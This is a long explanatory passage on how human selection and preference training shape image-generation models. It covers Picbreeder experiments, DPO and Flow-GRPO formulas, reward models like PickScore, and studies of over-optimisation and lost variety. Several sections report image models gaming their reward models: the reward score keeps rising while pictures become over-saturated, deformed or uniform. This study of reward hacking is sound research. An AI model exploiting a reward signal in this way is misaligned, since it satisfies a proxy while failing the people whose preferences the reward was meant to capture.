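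Gautheron and colleagues suggest why the effect might be real. They imagine a drawing as a row of switches, each set correctly or incorrectly. A random change usually helps while most switches are wrong, so bold editing works better at first. Once most are right, a random change usually does harm, and caution protects what earlier people achieved. If so, visible popularity would be most harmful early on, when there is still a lot to discover. Every market involved human selection, so the experiment measures the effect of showing people the popularity counts, not the effect of selection itself.

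### Programs in place of people

Another way to find out what people contribute is to replace them with a model. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt Picbreeder and used Gemini 2.5, a Google model that handles both images and text, to choose the pictures. Ten copies of the model worked at once, publishing to a shared collection and branching from each other's pictures. The researchers made each session last 20 generations because the copies otherwise tended to publish quickly and stop.

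The researchers measured variety with software that places similar pictures close together in an abstract space. They picked 100 representative pictures and calculated how far they had to reach around each one to cover the whole collection. They did this once for the pictures' appearance and once for short descriptions of their subjects. A third score measures how well the collection covers 1,824 names of everyday objects. Higher scores on all three measures indicate more variety.

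| Who chose | Variety of appearance | Variety of subject | Everyday objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.089 |
| Nobody (random choice) | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.080 |
| Gemini, standard setting | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.087 |
| Gemini, remembering ten steps | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.079 |
| Gemini, given 1,000 personalities | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.088 |

The random row provides a control that the original site lacked. People's choices led to a more varied collection than random choices did, even though repeated selection removes variety in models where everyone has the same taste. Picbreeder avoided this because different people followed different lines and nothing they published disappeared. In Falahati and colleagues' terms, each taste contributed its own picks. In its standard setting, Gemini produced better depictions of everyday objects than random choice did but added almost no variety.

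When Gemini had a longer memory, its choices narrowed the collection. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), the project's web page by Earle and colleagues, shows the top-rated pictures from one such run. All of them are drinks can lids seen from above, with titles such as "Pop Top" and the maximum score of 5. Gemini both chose the pictures and rated them, and highly rated pictures got a reserved place among those it could branch from, so a single taste and visible popularity reinforced each other.

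Giving Gemini 1,000 different personalities restored most of the variety, and the collection scored slightly higher than the human one on subjects. But part of it filled with fine, noisy patterns that show nothing recognisable. The measures evidently give high scores to some pictures that people would not value, and Earle and colleagues find the human collection more evocative. Their comparison with people is also less controlled than their comparison with random choice, because the human users came and went over several years, used a slightly different interface and could stop whenever they liked.

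Fernando and colleagues had encountered a simpler version of the problem in 2021. Their software repeatedly took two pictures, scored each for how well it matched a title, and replaced the lower-scoring picture with a mutated copy of the other. In a run for the title "scream", the picture at first came to look more like a scream. The score then kept rising while, to the researchers, the picture looked less and less like one. Trained image models can show the same divergence between score and human judgement, which researchers call over-optimisation. Fernando and colleagues responded by randomly distorting each picture before scoring it, so that a picture could no longer score well through a pattern that worked from only one exact view.

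Programs can also choose poorly for reasons unrelated to taste. In *Evolution & Foundation*, Banarse, Todd and colleagues (2026) used an earlier version of Gemini to breed abstract 3D forms, which the artist William Latham had previously done by eye. They showed it the same images 20 times in different orders. It tended to pick whichever came first, and when there were 12 images it seemed to overlook some of the later ones. The bias persisted with any number above two, so the researchers had it compare forms in pairs. Developers who use a program to imitate people's choices can shuffle the images to check whether it is responding to the pictures.

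### Loops in which nobody chooses

Arend Hintze and colleagues ran an experiment in which no one selected the images. They connected an image model to a captioning model and ran the loop for 100 rounds, using the caption of each picture as the prompt for the next. Although the starting prompts varied, the pictures drifted to a small set of generic scenes that the researchers called "visual elevator music", such as stormy lighthouses, grand interiors and cities at night.

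Each caption left out some detail, and the image model filled the gap with whatever it tended to draw. This was not model collapse, because neither model was learning from the other. Claidière, Kirby and Sperber's objection to DarwinTunes applies fully here, because the changes from one picture to the next were far from random. People choosing among the outputs of such a loop would have to overcome a constant pull towards lighthouses, whereas DarwinTunes' listeners had to overcome only random damage.

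Hintze and colleagues did not run a version of the loop in which people chose among several pictures at each round, so we can't tell from their result whether the loop drifted because no people were involved. Involving people might not have prevented the drift, since people also lose detail when they pass a story along a chain.

Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) came closer to a test in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, though with stories instead of pictures. They arranged people, AI agents or a mixture of both in a network, where each participant repeatedly chose a neighbour's story, rewrote it and passed it on. At first the AI-only networks produced the most creative and varied stories, but over time the stories from the mixed networks became more varied than theirs. Adding people therefore helped maintain variety, but they both chose and rewrote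 stories, so either activity could be responsible.

To isolate the effect of people's choices, researchers could run Hintze's loop with only one change, generating four pictures in each round. In one set of runs, a person would pick which picture to caption next, and in the other, the software would pick at random. If only the random runs ended in lighthouses, people's choices would explain the difference.

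## Experiments that train image models on human choices

In the experiments with audiences, people's choices shaped collections of tunes and drawings but were not used to train an image model. Developers have trained image models on such choices, then asked people to compare each model's pictures with those it made before the training. People usually prefer the newer pictures, often by a wide margin, so human choices do change what a model makes. But each experiment covers only one round of feedback and measures success by what raters like, so it can't show where a loop that runs for many model generations would end.

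An image model can be trained on human choices by having it imitate the pictures people chose, by giving it pairs of pictures labeled as winner and loser, or by using scores from a reward model.

### Fine-tuning on hand-picked pictures

The most direct method is to train an existing model a little longer on only pictures that people have picked, which developers call fine-tuning. Dai, Hou and colleagues (2023) did this at Meta in *Emu*, using a model already trained on 1.1 billion images.

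The team began with billions of candidate pictures. Automatic filters, including aesthetic scores and the number of likes, cut these to 200,000. Annotators then reduced them to 20,000, mainly by removing mediocre pictures, and specialists who understood photography chose the final 2,000. The specialists looked for balanced composition, directional light, vibrant colour and a clear subject. They also asked whether each picture was among the best they had ever seen of its kind. The team wrote new captions by hand.

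The fine-tuning was ordinary training, run for at most 15,000 steps of 64 pictures each, so the model saw each picture no more than about 480 times. The team stopped while the training error was still falling, because longer training on so few pictures made the model worse at drawing other things.

Five raters compared each pair of pictures from the tuned and untuned models without seeing the prompt. On 1,600 standard test prompts, they found the tuned model's picture more appealing 82.9% of the time and the untuned model's 15.4% of the time. On 2,100 prompts modelled on real users' requests, the figures were 91.2% and 7.9%. Other raters, who saw the prompt, also judged the tuned model somewhat more faithful to it.

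Tuning on 100 of the chosen pictures gave most of the improvement. The untuned model won 24.8% of comparisons against SDXL, a leading public model of the time. Tuning on 100 pictures raised this to 60.3%, and tuning on all 2,000 raised it to 67.0%. Dai and colleagues suggest that the model could already draw beautiful pictures and that tuning mostly restricted it to those.

The experiment lacks an important control, a copy of the model tuned on 2,000 randomly chosen pictures with equally careful captions. The team also raised a noise setting from 0.02 to 0.1 during tuning, which increases contrast, and raters may like higher contrast regardless of the training pictures. Selection probably explains much of the large gap, but the win rates measure the combined effect of the whole tuning procedure.

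### Training directly on pairs

Training a model to imitate people's favourite pictures makes no use of the ones they rejected. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) recorded both through a website where people could generate pictures from their own prompts. The site shows two pictures, and the user picks one or declares a tie. A new picture then replaces the rejected one, until the user changes the prompt. The researchers also tried showing four pictures at a time, as Midjourney does, but users agreed with each other more and stayed more engaged when they had two pictures and the option of a tie.

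The users were volunteers from social media, not paid annotators, and they were choosing pictures they wanted. For training, the researchers used a version of the data with 583,747 comparisons by 4,375 people.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a model on such pairs without a reward model. Researchers first developed it for language models. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook, presents it as a shortcut to the same goal as reinforcement learning. The shortcut starts from the earlier solution to preference training, in which an image's probability is proportional to π₀(x)·e^(r(x)/β). Solving for the reward gives

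r(x) = β · log(π(x)/π₀(x)) + constant

The constant is the same for both pictures in a pair, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry rule compares them. If a person chose x⁺ over x⁻, the loss, which training tries to make small, is

−log σ( β·log(π(x⁺)/π₀(x⁺)) − β·log(π(x⁻)/π₀(x⁻)) )

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in reward into a probability. The loss falls when the new model's probability of drawing the chosen picture grows by a larger factor than its probability of drawing the rejected one. Suppose a model starts out drawing butterflies A and B equally often, β is 1 and 73% of people pick A. The average loss is then lowest when the trained model draws A 73% of the time, the same result as with the reward and penalty earlier.

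Image models need a modified version because π(x), the probability that the model generates one exact picture, is hard to calculate. A language model's probability for a sentence is the product of its probabilities for the successive words. But an image model can reach the same picture through many different sequences of noisy intermediate pictures, and the picture's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all those sequences.

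*Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) summarises how Diffusion-DPO, which Bram Wallace and colleagues published in 2024, gets round this. The method first applies the loss to the whole sequence from noise to picture, and uses Jensen's inequality to replace that loss with an upper bound that needs only one step at a time. It then uses the network's error at removing noise as a stand-in for probability, because the better a network recovers a picture from noise, the more likely it is to draw that picture.

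In practice, the software adds noise ε to both pictures. The network in training and a frozen copy of the original each estimate the noise, and the software calculates how much larger the new network's error is:

d(x) = ‖ε − ε_new(x_t)‖² − ‖ε − ε_old(x_t)‖²

In the form that *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) gives, the loss is

−log σ( −βTω · [d(x⁺) − d(x⁻)] )

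T is the number of denoising steps and ω is a weight that depends on the amount of noise. Suppose the original network's error is 0.20 on both pictures, and training lowers the error to 0.18 on the chosen picture and raises it to 0.21 on the rejected one. The bracket is then −0.03. If βTω is 50, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.20.

Errors of 0.21 and 0.24 would give the same loss, although the network would be worse at both pictures. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the errors, it can fall during training even as the model gets worse at drawing the pictures people chose.

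*Lens* (2026), a report on a recent image model, describes methods that train on chosen and rejected pictures as simpler and more stable than reinforcement learning, which has to generate new pictures throughout training. The Picsart team also used this kind of training, and its 76% win rate gives some idea of the possible gain, though a program did the judging.

### Reward models that predict choices

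A set of human comparisons is finite and covers only pictures that earlier models made, but a reward model trained on it can score any number of new pictures. Kirstain and colleagues trained one, PickScore, on the Pick-a-Pic comparisons. They started from CLIP, a program that turns a text and a picture into two lists of numbers, which match more closely the better the text describes the picture. PickScore measures that match, and they fitted it to people's choices with the Bradley-Terry rule, counting a tie as an even chance for each picture. The training took less than an hour on eight processors.

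The researchers tested several predictors on 500 comparisons that they had kept out of training. A predictor earned one point for a correct prediction and half a point if either the prediction or the user's answer, but not both, was a tie.

| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 56.8% |
| Aesthetics predictor | 56.8% |
| CLIP without preference data | 60.8% |
| ImageReward | 61.1% |
| HPS | 66.7% |
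| Human experts | 68.0% |
| PickScore | 70.5% |

ImageReward and HPS (Human Preference Score) are reward models that other teams built at about the same time. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) describes the HPS data as 25,205 choices by members of the Stable Foundation community on Discord, covering about 98,000 images. The HPS series has continued to *HPSv3++* (2026). The test gives PickScore an advantage over the other two models, because only PickScore was trained on choices by users of the same website.

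Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's result superhuman, but with 500 comparisons, its 2.5-point lead over the experts could easily be chance. The experts were the researchers' friends and colleagues, who had to guess what a stranger had wanted from a prompt. Their score of 68.0% mostly shows how much of a person's choice other people cannot predict. The aesthetics predictor did no better than guessing, although developers use programs of this kind to filter training images.

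A reward model can simply filter images. When PickScore selected the best of several images that a model had generated from different starting noise and slightly different wordings of the prompt, raters preferred its selection to the model's ordinary output 71.4% of the time.

### Reinforcement learning against a reward model

Reinforcement learning uses the scores from this filter to train the image model, making high-scoring pictures more probable. The approach goes back to DDPO, which Kevin Black and colleagues introduced in 2023. They treated generating a picture as a series of decisions. At each step, the model produces a slightly cleaner picture from the prompt and the current noisy one. It receives a reward only once the picture is finished.

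Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, extended the method to the flow-matching models that now dominate. These models posed a problem because they make no random decisions after the starting noise, so there is nothing to make more or less probable. Liu and colleagues therefore add a little fresh noise at every step:

next x = x + [v + (σ²/2t)·(x + (1 − t)v)]·Δt + σ·√|Δt|·ε

Here v is the direction the network predicts, Δt is the step (negative, because t runs from 1 down to 0), and σ sets the amount of fresh noise ε. The term with σ² offsets the added noise, so the model still produces the same mix of pictures. Each step is now a random draw from a bell curve, whose centre depends on the network and whose width is fixed by the developers. The software can therefore calculate how probable each draw was.

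One update then goes as follows:

1. The software generates a group of pictures for one prompt, 24 in the released versions. It uses 10 denoising steps instead of the usual 40, which made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward.
2. The reward model scores each finished picture.
3. The software subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the picture's advantage, A. For four pictures with scores of 21, 22, 22 and 23, the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41.
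4. For every step that led to a picture, the software calculates ρ, the step's probability under the current network divided by its probability under the network that drew the picture.
5. It adjusts the network to increase the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ)·A) − β·KL. Steps that led to above-average pictures become more probable, and steps that led to below-average ones become less so.
6. The updated network draws new pictures, and the cycle starts again.

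The function clip(ρ) keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε now stands for a small limit set by the developers. If ε is 0.1, raising the probability of a good step by more than 10% in a single update brings no further gain. The KL penalty limits how far the model changes over the whole of training.

The network learns only from differences in score within a group, so if all 24 pictures score the same, every advantage is zero and it learns nothing from them. Similarly, choosing had no effect in Ferbach and colleagues' loop when all the images on offer were equally good. In *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) save computing time by dropping prompts for which the model's pictures all get similar scores.

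With PickScore as the reward, Liu and colleagues raised the average score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 21.72 to 23.31. By PickScore's own formula, a picture that scores 1.59 higher than another should be preferred about 83% of the time. Because they had trained the model on PickScore, the researchers also tested it with four other scoring programs, and it scored higher than the original model on all of them. None of these scores came directly from people, though, and some of the programs had learned from similar human data. Training without the KL penalty raised the PickScore result slightly more, but the pictures converged on a single style.

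Liu and colleagues report that their method beat fine-tuning and a form of DPO by a large margin. A successor called DiffusionNFT does not use the step probabilities. It adds noise to a finished picture, as in ordinary training, and adjusts the network towards recovering high-scoring pictures and away from recovering low-scoring ones. Ban and colleagues used DiffusionNFT to train their models on Arena votes.

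### What current developers do

Recent technical reports describe similar training sequences. Developers train on a huge collection, fine-tune on a small, carefully chosen one, and finish with preference training. ByteDance used this sequence for the models in *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) and *Seedream 4.0* (2025). *Seedream 4.0* reports that every stage brought a significant improvement but gives no separate figures for each stage.

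*Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained for 950,000 steps on broad collections and then for about 10,000 steps, roughly 1% of the total, on strictly filtered and manually curated pictures. For preference training, Xu and colleagues had annotators score pictures and built three reward models, for faithfulness to the prompt, aesthetics and portraits. They trained a separate model for image editing and then taught a single network to imitate both models.

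*Wan-Image* (2026) trained aesthetic experts to label pairs of pictures, and combined DPO with several kinds of reward-based training in a cascade. It found that a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons did not reliably predict how well the model would work in training, and switched to a test with more varied sources. This finding is a reason not to read too much into the ranking of PickScore and its rivals.

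| Model | Human judgements | Preference training | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan-Image | Pairs labelled by aesthetic experts | DPO and reward-based methods | Win score up 15–50%, depending on the task |
| Qwen-Image-2.0-RL | Annotators' scores from 1 to 5 | Method based on Flow-GRPO | Arena rating from 1115 to 1193 |
| FLUX.2-dev, trained by Ban and colleagues | About 5 million Arena votes, plus automatic checklists | DiffusionNFT | Arena rating from 1133 to 1202 |
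| Ideogram 4, trained by Ban and colleagues | The same votes and checklists | DiffusionNFT | Arena rating from 1204 to 1224 |

Each gain is measured against the same model before preference training. The Arena ratings are the most informative because they come from new, blind votes by the public. On the usual Elo scale, a 78-point lead means winning about 61% of direct comparisons, a 69-point lead about 60%, and a 20-point lead about 53%. These margins are much smaller than Emu's, probably because the models had already been fine-tuned or otherwise refined before the comparison.

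Xu and colleagues also report that the Qwen model's overall score rose from 55.2 to 57.8 out of 100 when judged by a program trained on the labels of a different group, 80 professional artists. The largest gain, 6.7 points, was in creative generation.

### Changing only the human signal

Comparing ratings before and after training does not separate the effect of human choices from the effect of the rest of the procedure. Ban and colleagues came closer to separating them by keeping the image model and training method fixed and varying the number of votes used to train the reward model. They had Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, compare the trained model's pictures with the original's on 1,000 prompts.

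| Votes used to train the reward model | Win rate over the original |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 53.7% |
| 100,000 | 60.7% |
| 500,000 | 61.1% |
| 5.6 million | 64.2% |

Since the rest of the training setup stayed the same, the 10.5-point rise must come from the reward model being trained on more votes. This is good evidence that the content of people's choices matters, and not just the extra training. Most of the gain came from the first 100,000 votes. The difference between 100,000 and 500,000 votes could easily be due to chance, and Ban and colleagues trained each version only once.

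They also replaced the Arena reward model with PickScore, which was trained on different people's choices. With Gemini as the judge, the version trained with Arena votes scored higher, at 64.2% to 58.1%. With GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, as the judge, PickScore's version scored higher, at 61.1% to 56.1%. So a comparison between two sets of human choices can depend on which model judges the images. The two reward models also differ greatly in size and design, so even if the judges had agreed, the result would not have shown whose choices were better to train on.

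Training on votes alone achieved little. With the Arena reward model as the only reward, the trained model won 50.7% of comparisons, no better than the original, and on Ideogram 4 it won 26.6%. The reward score kept rising during training after the pictures had stopped improving. Training also went badly when the only reward came from a program that checked whether each picture contained what the prompt asked for, with a win rate of 36.6% on FLUX.2-dev. Combining the two rewards, and adding a penalty for unrequested extras on prompts that called for precision, produced the 64.2% win rate. People's votes evidently carry information that the checklists lack, but too little about missing objects and other specific faults to guide training on their own.

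Xu and colleagues trained one reward model on people's choices between two pictures and another on people's scores from 1 to 5, using the same kind of program and pictures from the same pool of models. They report that training on the scores gave better texture and fewer flaws, which they attribute to a score recording how good a picture is, while a choice records only which is better. However, their evidence consists of example pictures. The annotators' instructions also differed, since those who compared pairs had to put faithfulness to the prompt first and beauty last, while those who gave scores judged only quality and realism. This difference could explain the result as well as the format does.

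### How training differs from selecting

In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) tested whether a model trained on a reward draws only what a careful person would have picked from the old model's output. If so, feedback would just be a convenient form of filtering. They used a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that Liu and colleagues had trained with Flow-GRPO. The reward came from an object detector rather than from human taste. The detector marked each picture right or wrong by checking whether it contained the requested objects in the right number, colour and position.

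Zhang and Liu generated 32 pictures with the original model and 32 with the trained one for each of 553 prompts. For single objects, pairs of objects, counting and colours, one picture from the trained model was as likely to be right as the best of 4 to 10 from the original. Given 32 attempts, the original could already produce a correct picture for nearly every prompt. Training made correct pictures more frequent, which Zhang and Liu call sharpening. Someone could have had the same result by generating more pictures with the original model and sorting through them.

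The results were different for spatial relations, such as "a cup left of an umbrella", where the original model got 16% of pictures right and the trained model got 94%. Even the best of 128 pictures from the original was worse than a single picture from the trained model. The trained model also succeeded 93% of the time on 31 spatial prompts that the original had failed in all 32 attempts, which Zhang and Liu call "unlocking".

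Their explanation is that all prompts share one network. The model can't learn how to succeed from a group of pictures that are all failures, and if it gets a prompt right 1% of the time, 79% of groups of 24 will contain no correct picture. But the original model failed at many relations for the same reason. When it drew both objects for one of the 31 hard prompts, it arranged them as requested only 5% of the time. Training on successes from easier prompts made the network more likely to follow words like "left of", and this carried over to the hard prompts, where the trained model got the arrangement right 98% of the time.

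This qualifies the argument that selection can't produce what a model never draws. In the mathematical loops, each image's probability changes only through its own successes. In a real network, choosing one image also changes the probability of others that nobody has seen. This carry-over has limits. For "a purple bear", the original model always drew a purple toy, which the detector rejected, and success with other prompts did not change that interpretation.

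Filtering still accounts for a large part of the benefit. Picking the best of eight pictures from the original model recovered 90% of the gain on everything except spatial relations, and 41% of the gain on those. The rest of the gain appeared later in training. In their own training run, which excluded 20 kinds of object, Zhang and Liu found that the first 26,000 pictures brought a gain equivalent to about one extra attempt per prompt. The model needed 44,000 to 78,000 pictures devoted to spatial relations before it began to solve ones the original model could not, first with objects it had trained on and then, more slowly, with the excluded objects.

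## What preference training costs

Anyone can check the reward in Zhang and Liu's experiment by looking at whether a cup is left of an umbrella. Developers who train on taste can't check it this way, so they rely on a reward model. As the model's score rises, the pictures can become more alike or get worse in ways the score doesn't measure.

### A stored copy of people's choices

A reward model gives each picture a single score, based on choices people made among pictures from the image models of the time. Even PickScore predicted only about 70% of the choices in its own test. The reward model also stays fixed while the image model changes, so training can soon produce pictures unlike any those people saw.

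Suppose people's liking for a picture equals the vividness of its colour up to 6 on a ten-point scale, then falls by one point for each further step. If they voted only on pictures between 2 and 5, a reward model could fit every vote by learning that more vivid colour is always better. Preference training would then push the colour to 10. For a picture that started at 4, the model's score would rise from 4 to 10 while people's liking fell from 4 to 2. This is over-optimisation, and it can happen even when no voter makes a mistake.

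In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), researchers trained an image model to score higher on HPSv2, a later version of the Human Preference Score. The score kept rising, but around step 160 the images began to turn severely over-saturated.

The researchers attribute part of the problem to the training method. Flow-GRPO calculates each picture's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the picture's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation, so scores of 22.00, 22.01, 22.01 and 22.02 give the same advantages as scores of 21, 22, 22 and 23. Once all the pictures in a group are about equally good, the network learns from differences that may be only error in the reward model.

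Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the model Janus-Pro on one reward at a time and tracked the others. With HPS as the reward, the HPS and aesthetic scores rose, but the model got worse at including the objects requested in prompts. PickScore, which learned from other people's choices, did not rise consistently. With an object detector as the reward, the requested objects appeared more reliably, but in simpler scenes with lower aesthetic scores.

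Every reward they tried also led to deformed pictures, with bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merging into a bear's head. To find out why, they collected 202 pairs of pictures in which only one had a visible deformity. HPS scored the undeformed picture higher in 108 pairs, about the rate expected by chance. A widely used aesthetic predictor did so in only 84.

Training with other rewards can change images in different ways. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) shows pictures from late in a training run, some with people who weren't requested in the prompt and others that have drifted towards an animated style.

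Still, a flawed reward can do more good than harm. Hong and colleagues' HPS-trained model scored 0.36 overall on WISE, a separate benchmark, compared with 0.28 for the original model, and it improved in realism as well as beauty. The damage probably depends on how far training goes. In the colour example, people would have been better off if training had stopped at 6.

Researchers can also misjudge the damage if they measure it with a program that resembles the reward. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared single pictures from a model trained with a detector as its reward against the best of 16 from the untrained model. In people's judgments, the trained model was 5.5 percentage points ahead. A detector of the same kind as the reward showed a lead about twice as large, and a judge of the same kind as the program that had picked the best of 16 showed no gap. The reward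 concerned correctness, not taste, but the lesson applies to the many studies of taste that use programs as judges.

### Measuring the loss of variety

A model can also lose variety while each of its pictures stays good. To measure this, a program can turn each picture into a list of numbers, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The similarity of two pictures is the sum of the products of the numbers in the same position on each list. It is 1 for identical lists and 0 for unrelated ones, and the average over all pairs shows how alike the pictures are.

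Suppose three butterfly pictures have the lists (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The similarities between them are 0, 0.6 and 0.8, which average 0.47. If the second picture's list becomes (0.8, 0.6) after training, the similarities become 0.8, 0.6 and 0.96, and the average rises to 0.79. The average is a crude measure because very different sets of pictures can have the same one. Four pictures that consist of two identical pairs, with nothing in common between the pairs, average 0.33, and so do four different pictures that each have a similarity of 0.33 to the rest.

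In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to faces. Their term "preference mode collapse" describes a model narrowing to a few high-scoring kinds of picture when trained on a preference score. They trained FLUX.1-dev, a model from the German company Black Forest Labs, with several methods.

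Their 3,200 test prompts each ask for something specific, such as an elderly South Asian woman with arched eyebrows, a painting in one of 27 styles, or an image in muted colours. Style coverage measures how wide a range of real paintings the generated ones resemble, compared with the range that a separate set of real paintings resembles. Tonal range is the sum of the spreads in saturation, brightness and contrast. The last column shows results for D²-Align, the researchers' own remedy.

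| Measure | Before training | Flow-GRPO, HPS reward | Flow-GRPO, HPS and CLIP rewards | D²-Align, HPS reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS score | 0.310 | 0.367 | 0.343 | 0.343 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.42 | 5.89 | 6.06 | 6.45 |
| Requested objects present | 0.663 | 0.517 | 0.636 | 0.636 |
| Similarity of faces (lower is more varied) | 0.280 | 0.391 | 0.276 | 0.251 |
| Style coverage | 0.179 | 0.044 | 0.133 | 0.253 |
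| Variety of layout | 0.563 | 0.389 | 0.506 | 0.636 |
| Tonal range | 0.408 | 0.168 | 0.316 | 0.412 |

With HPS as the only reward, Flow-GRPO raised the HPS score by 18% but cut style coverage by three quarters. Because the prompts called for varied styles, the drop in coverage also means that the trained model followed them less closely. A user who asked it for black and white might still have got its usual glossy look.

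People noticed the difference. Twenty evaluators saw pictures from five models and chose the one that best showed the requested variety, so an average model would get 20% of the choices. For tone, the original model got 26.7% and the Flow-GRPO version got 7.7%. For style, the original got 18.2% and the Flow-GRPO version got 8.6%.

Chen and colleagues were introducing a replacement for the existing methods, so they had a reason to make those methods look bad. They also ran Flow-GRPO with settings from training on a different reward, PickScore, and careful tuning might have reduced the narrowing. But Liu and colleagues, who developed Flow-GRPO, had seen the same kind of narrowing when they trained on PickScore without a KL penalty, although measures of image quality did not fall.

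### The "AI look" and FLUX.1 Krea

Many people recognise generated pictures by their shiny surfaces, waxy skin, bright light and blurred backgrounds. In 2025 Krea, a company that sells image-generation tools, released FLUX.1 Krea, a model built with Black Forest Labs to avoid this look.

The blog post *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) quotes Krea's explanation. Krea partly blamed the programs developers use to filter training pictures. It found that LAION Aesthetics, the scorer the LongCat team used, strongly favoured pictures of women, blurry backgrounds, soft textures and bright images. It also blamed developers for combining the preferences of people with different tastes. If one user loves high-fashion photography and another likes minimalist drawings, Krea argued, a model trained on both sets of choices is "not biased enough to make either party happy". Krea made an exception for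 matters with a right answer, such as anatomy and text rendering, where it thought large and varied data helped.

Suppose half of the raters love photography and the other half love drawings. The photography lovers give a photograph a reward of 2 and a drawing 0, the drawing lovers do the opposite, and both groups give a soft, pleasant compromise 1.2. The photograph and the drawing each average 1, so a model that maximises the average reward produces only the compromise, even though no rater likes it best.

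That is the best policy for a model that returns one picture without knowing who is asking, but not when users can choose among several. If the model produced photographs and drawings equally often and showed four pictures at a time, each user would have a 15 in 16 chance of seeing at least one of the kind they prefer, and the average reward of the picture they picked would be about 1.9. Preference training usually scores each picture by itself, so the reward doesn't include the value of having different pictures to choose from.

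Krea took a version of FLUX.1 whose look had not yet been refined and fine-tuned it on hand-picked images. It then used its own preference data to fit the model to a specific artistic direction. According to Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea*, the team found that fewer than a million carefully chosen images worked better than larger collections of mixed quality. Training on public preference datasets had tended to produce symmetrical, bland compositions and soft textures.

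The published evidence that this worked is thin. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* reports that the model beat earlier open models in human preference tests and matched the company's own FLUX1.1 [pro], but gives no figures. Black Forest Labs and Krea both profit if people use the model. A general preference test is also an odd test of a model built on the idea that general preference is misleading. The blogger who quoted Krea had an OpenAI model and FLUX.1 Krea recreate three photographs from written descriptions. For a picture of a cat, the blogger found OpenAI's version more correct and Krea's much more attractive, but this is one person's opinion.

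A proper test of Krea's theory would require training two copies of the same model in the same way, one on votes from people with a shared taste and the other on an equal number of votes from a mixed crowd. Krea changed the votes, the fine-tuning pictures and the training method together, so even a large improvement would not show that averaging had caused the AI look.

Choosing a taste deliberately does not necessarily bring more variety either. In the mathematical loops, a single taste narrows the output more than several do. Krea had replaced a look that emerged by default with one chosen on purpose. *Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, Millon and colleagues) describes the company's next model as a system for exploring many styles, and says that aesthetic scores are used only to discard extremely poor pictures, because blur can be deliberate. At a 2026 conference, Krea's researcher showed four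 varied pictures from Krea 2 for the prompt "burning skull" above four similar orange skulls from an OpenAI model (AI Engineer, 2026). The contrast is striking, but the company chose the example.

Users of other systems have made similar complaints. In the discussion under *Please stop using mediocre AI art in your posts*, one commenter writes that DALL-E 3 draws fewer extra limbs and follows prompts better than the unnamed model it replaced in Microsoft's image creator, but mostly produces "kitsch". The post's author found that Midjourney had also become more generic, then got good results from it with other prompts. Another commenter blames preference training. These anecdotes come from a few people with their own favourite prompts, and the companies changed many things between versions, so the anecdotes don't establish the cause.

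### Remedies and their prices

The most common remedy is the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to include the right objects, with and without the penalty. Both versions scored 0.95 on the task. On DeQA, a program that rates image quality, the original model scored 4.07, the version with the penalty 4.01 and the version without it 2.77. With PickScore as the reward, the penalty prevented the collapse into one style and still allowed 94% of the gain in score. However, the researchers show the difference in variety only through example pictures. Training took longer with the penalty, and some prompts still produced over-optimised pictures.

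Researchers disagree about how much the penalty holds a model back. *iADD* (2026) compares methods' variety at the same reward and their reward at the same variety. It reports that a version with the penalty did worse than its own method without one. In *Flow-DPPO* (2026), a moderate penalty improved the final result on a test of prompt-following and lowered none of the rewards. The two studies used different models and training methods, so both findings may be right.

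*GARDO* (2025) offers a compromise by penalising only pictures whose reward seems unreliable and periodically replacing the starting point with a newer version of the model. It reports that this method learned as fast as training without a penalty and did better on measures outside the training reward. However, because the starting point moves, the penalty no longer limits how far the model can move in total.

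Developers can also improve the reward. *Pref-GRPO* replaced each picture's score with the share of comparisons it wins against others in its group, and the pictures no longer deteriorated over long training. Comparing every pair in a group of 24 takes 276 comparisons, while scoring the pictures takes 24 evaluations. Hong and colleagues added a second reward for the absence of deformities, built from only about 200 example images. Combined with HPS, it raised realism on WISE from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55.

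A more direct way to preserve variety is to reward it. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that *DiverseGRPO* (2025) raised the Vendi score, roughly the number of distinct pictures in a set, by 13–18% with no loss of quality. Lee and colleagues rewarded variety when training a language model to expand users' short prompts into detailed ones. When they gradually reduced the reward's weight, the results quickly became less varied, so they had to keep the reward throughout training. Any such reward also depends on how a program measures difference. In the rebuilt Picbreeder, noisy patterns with nothing recognisable in them counted as variety.

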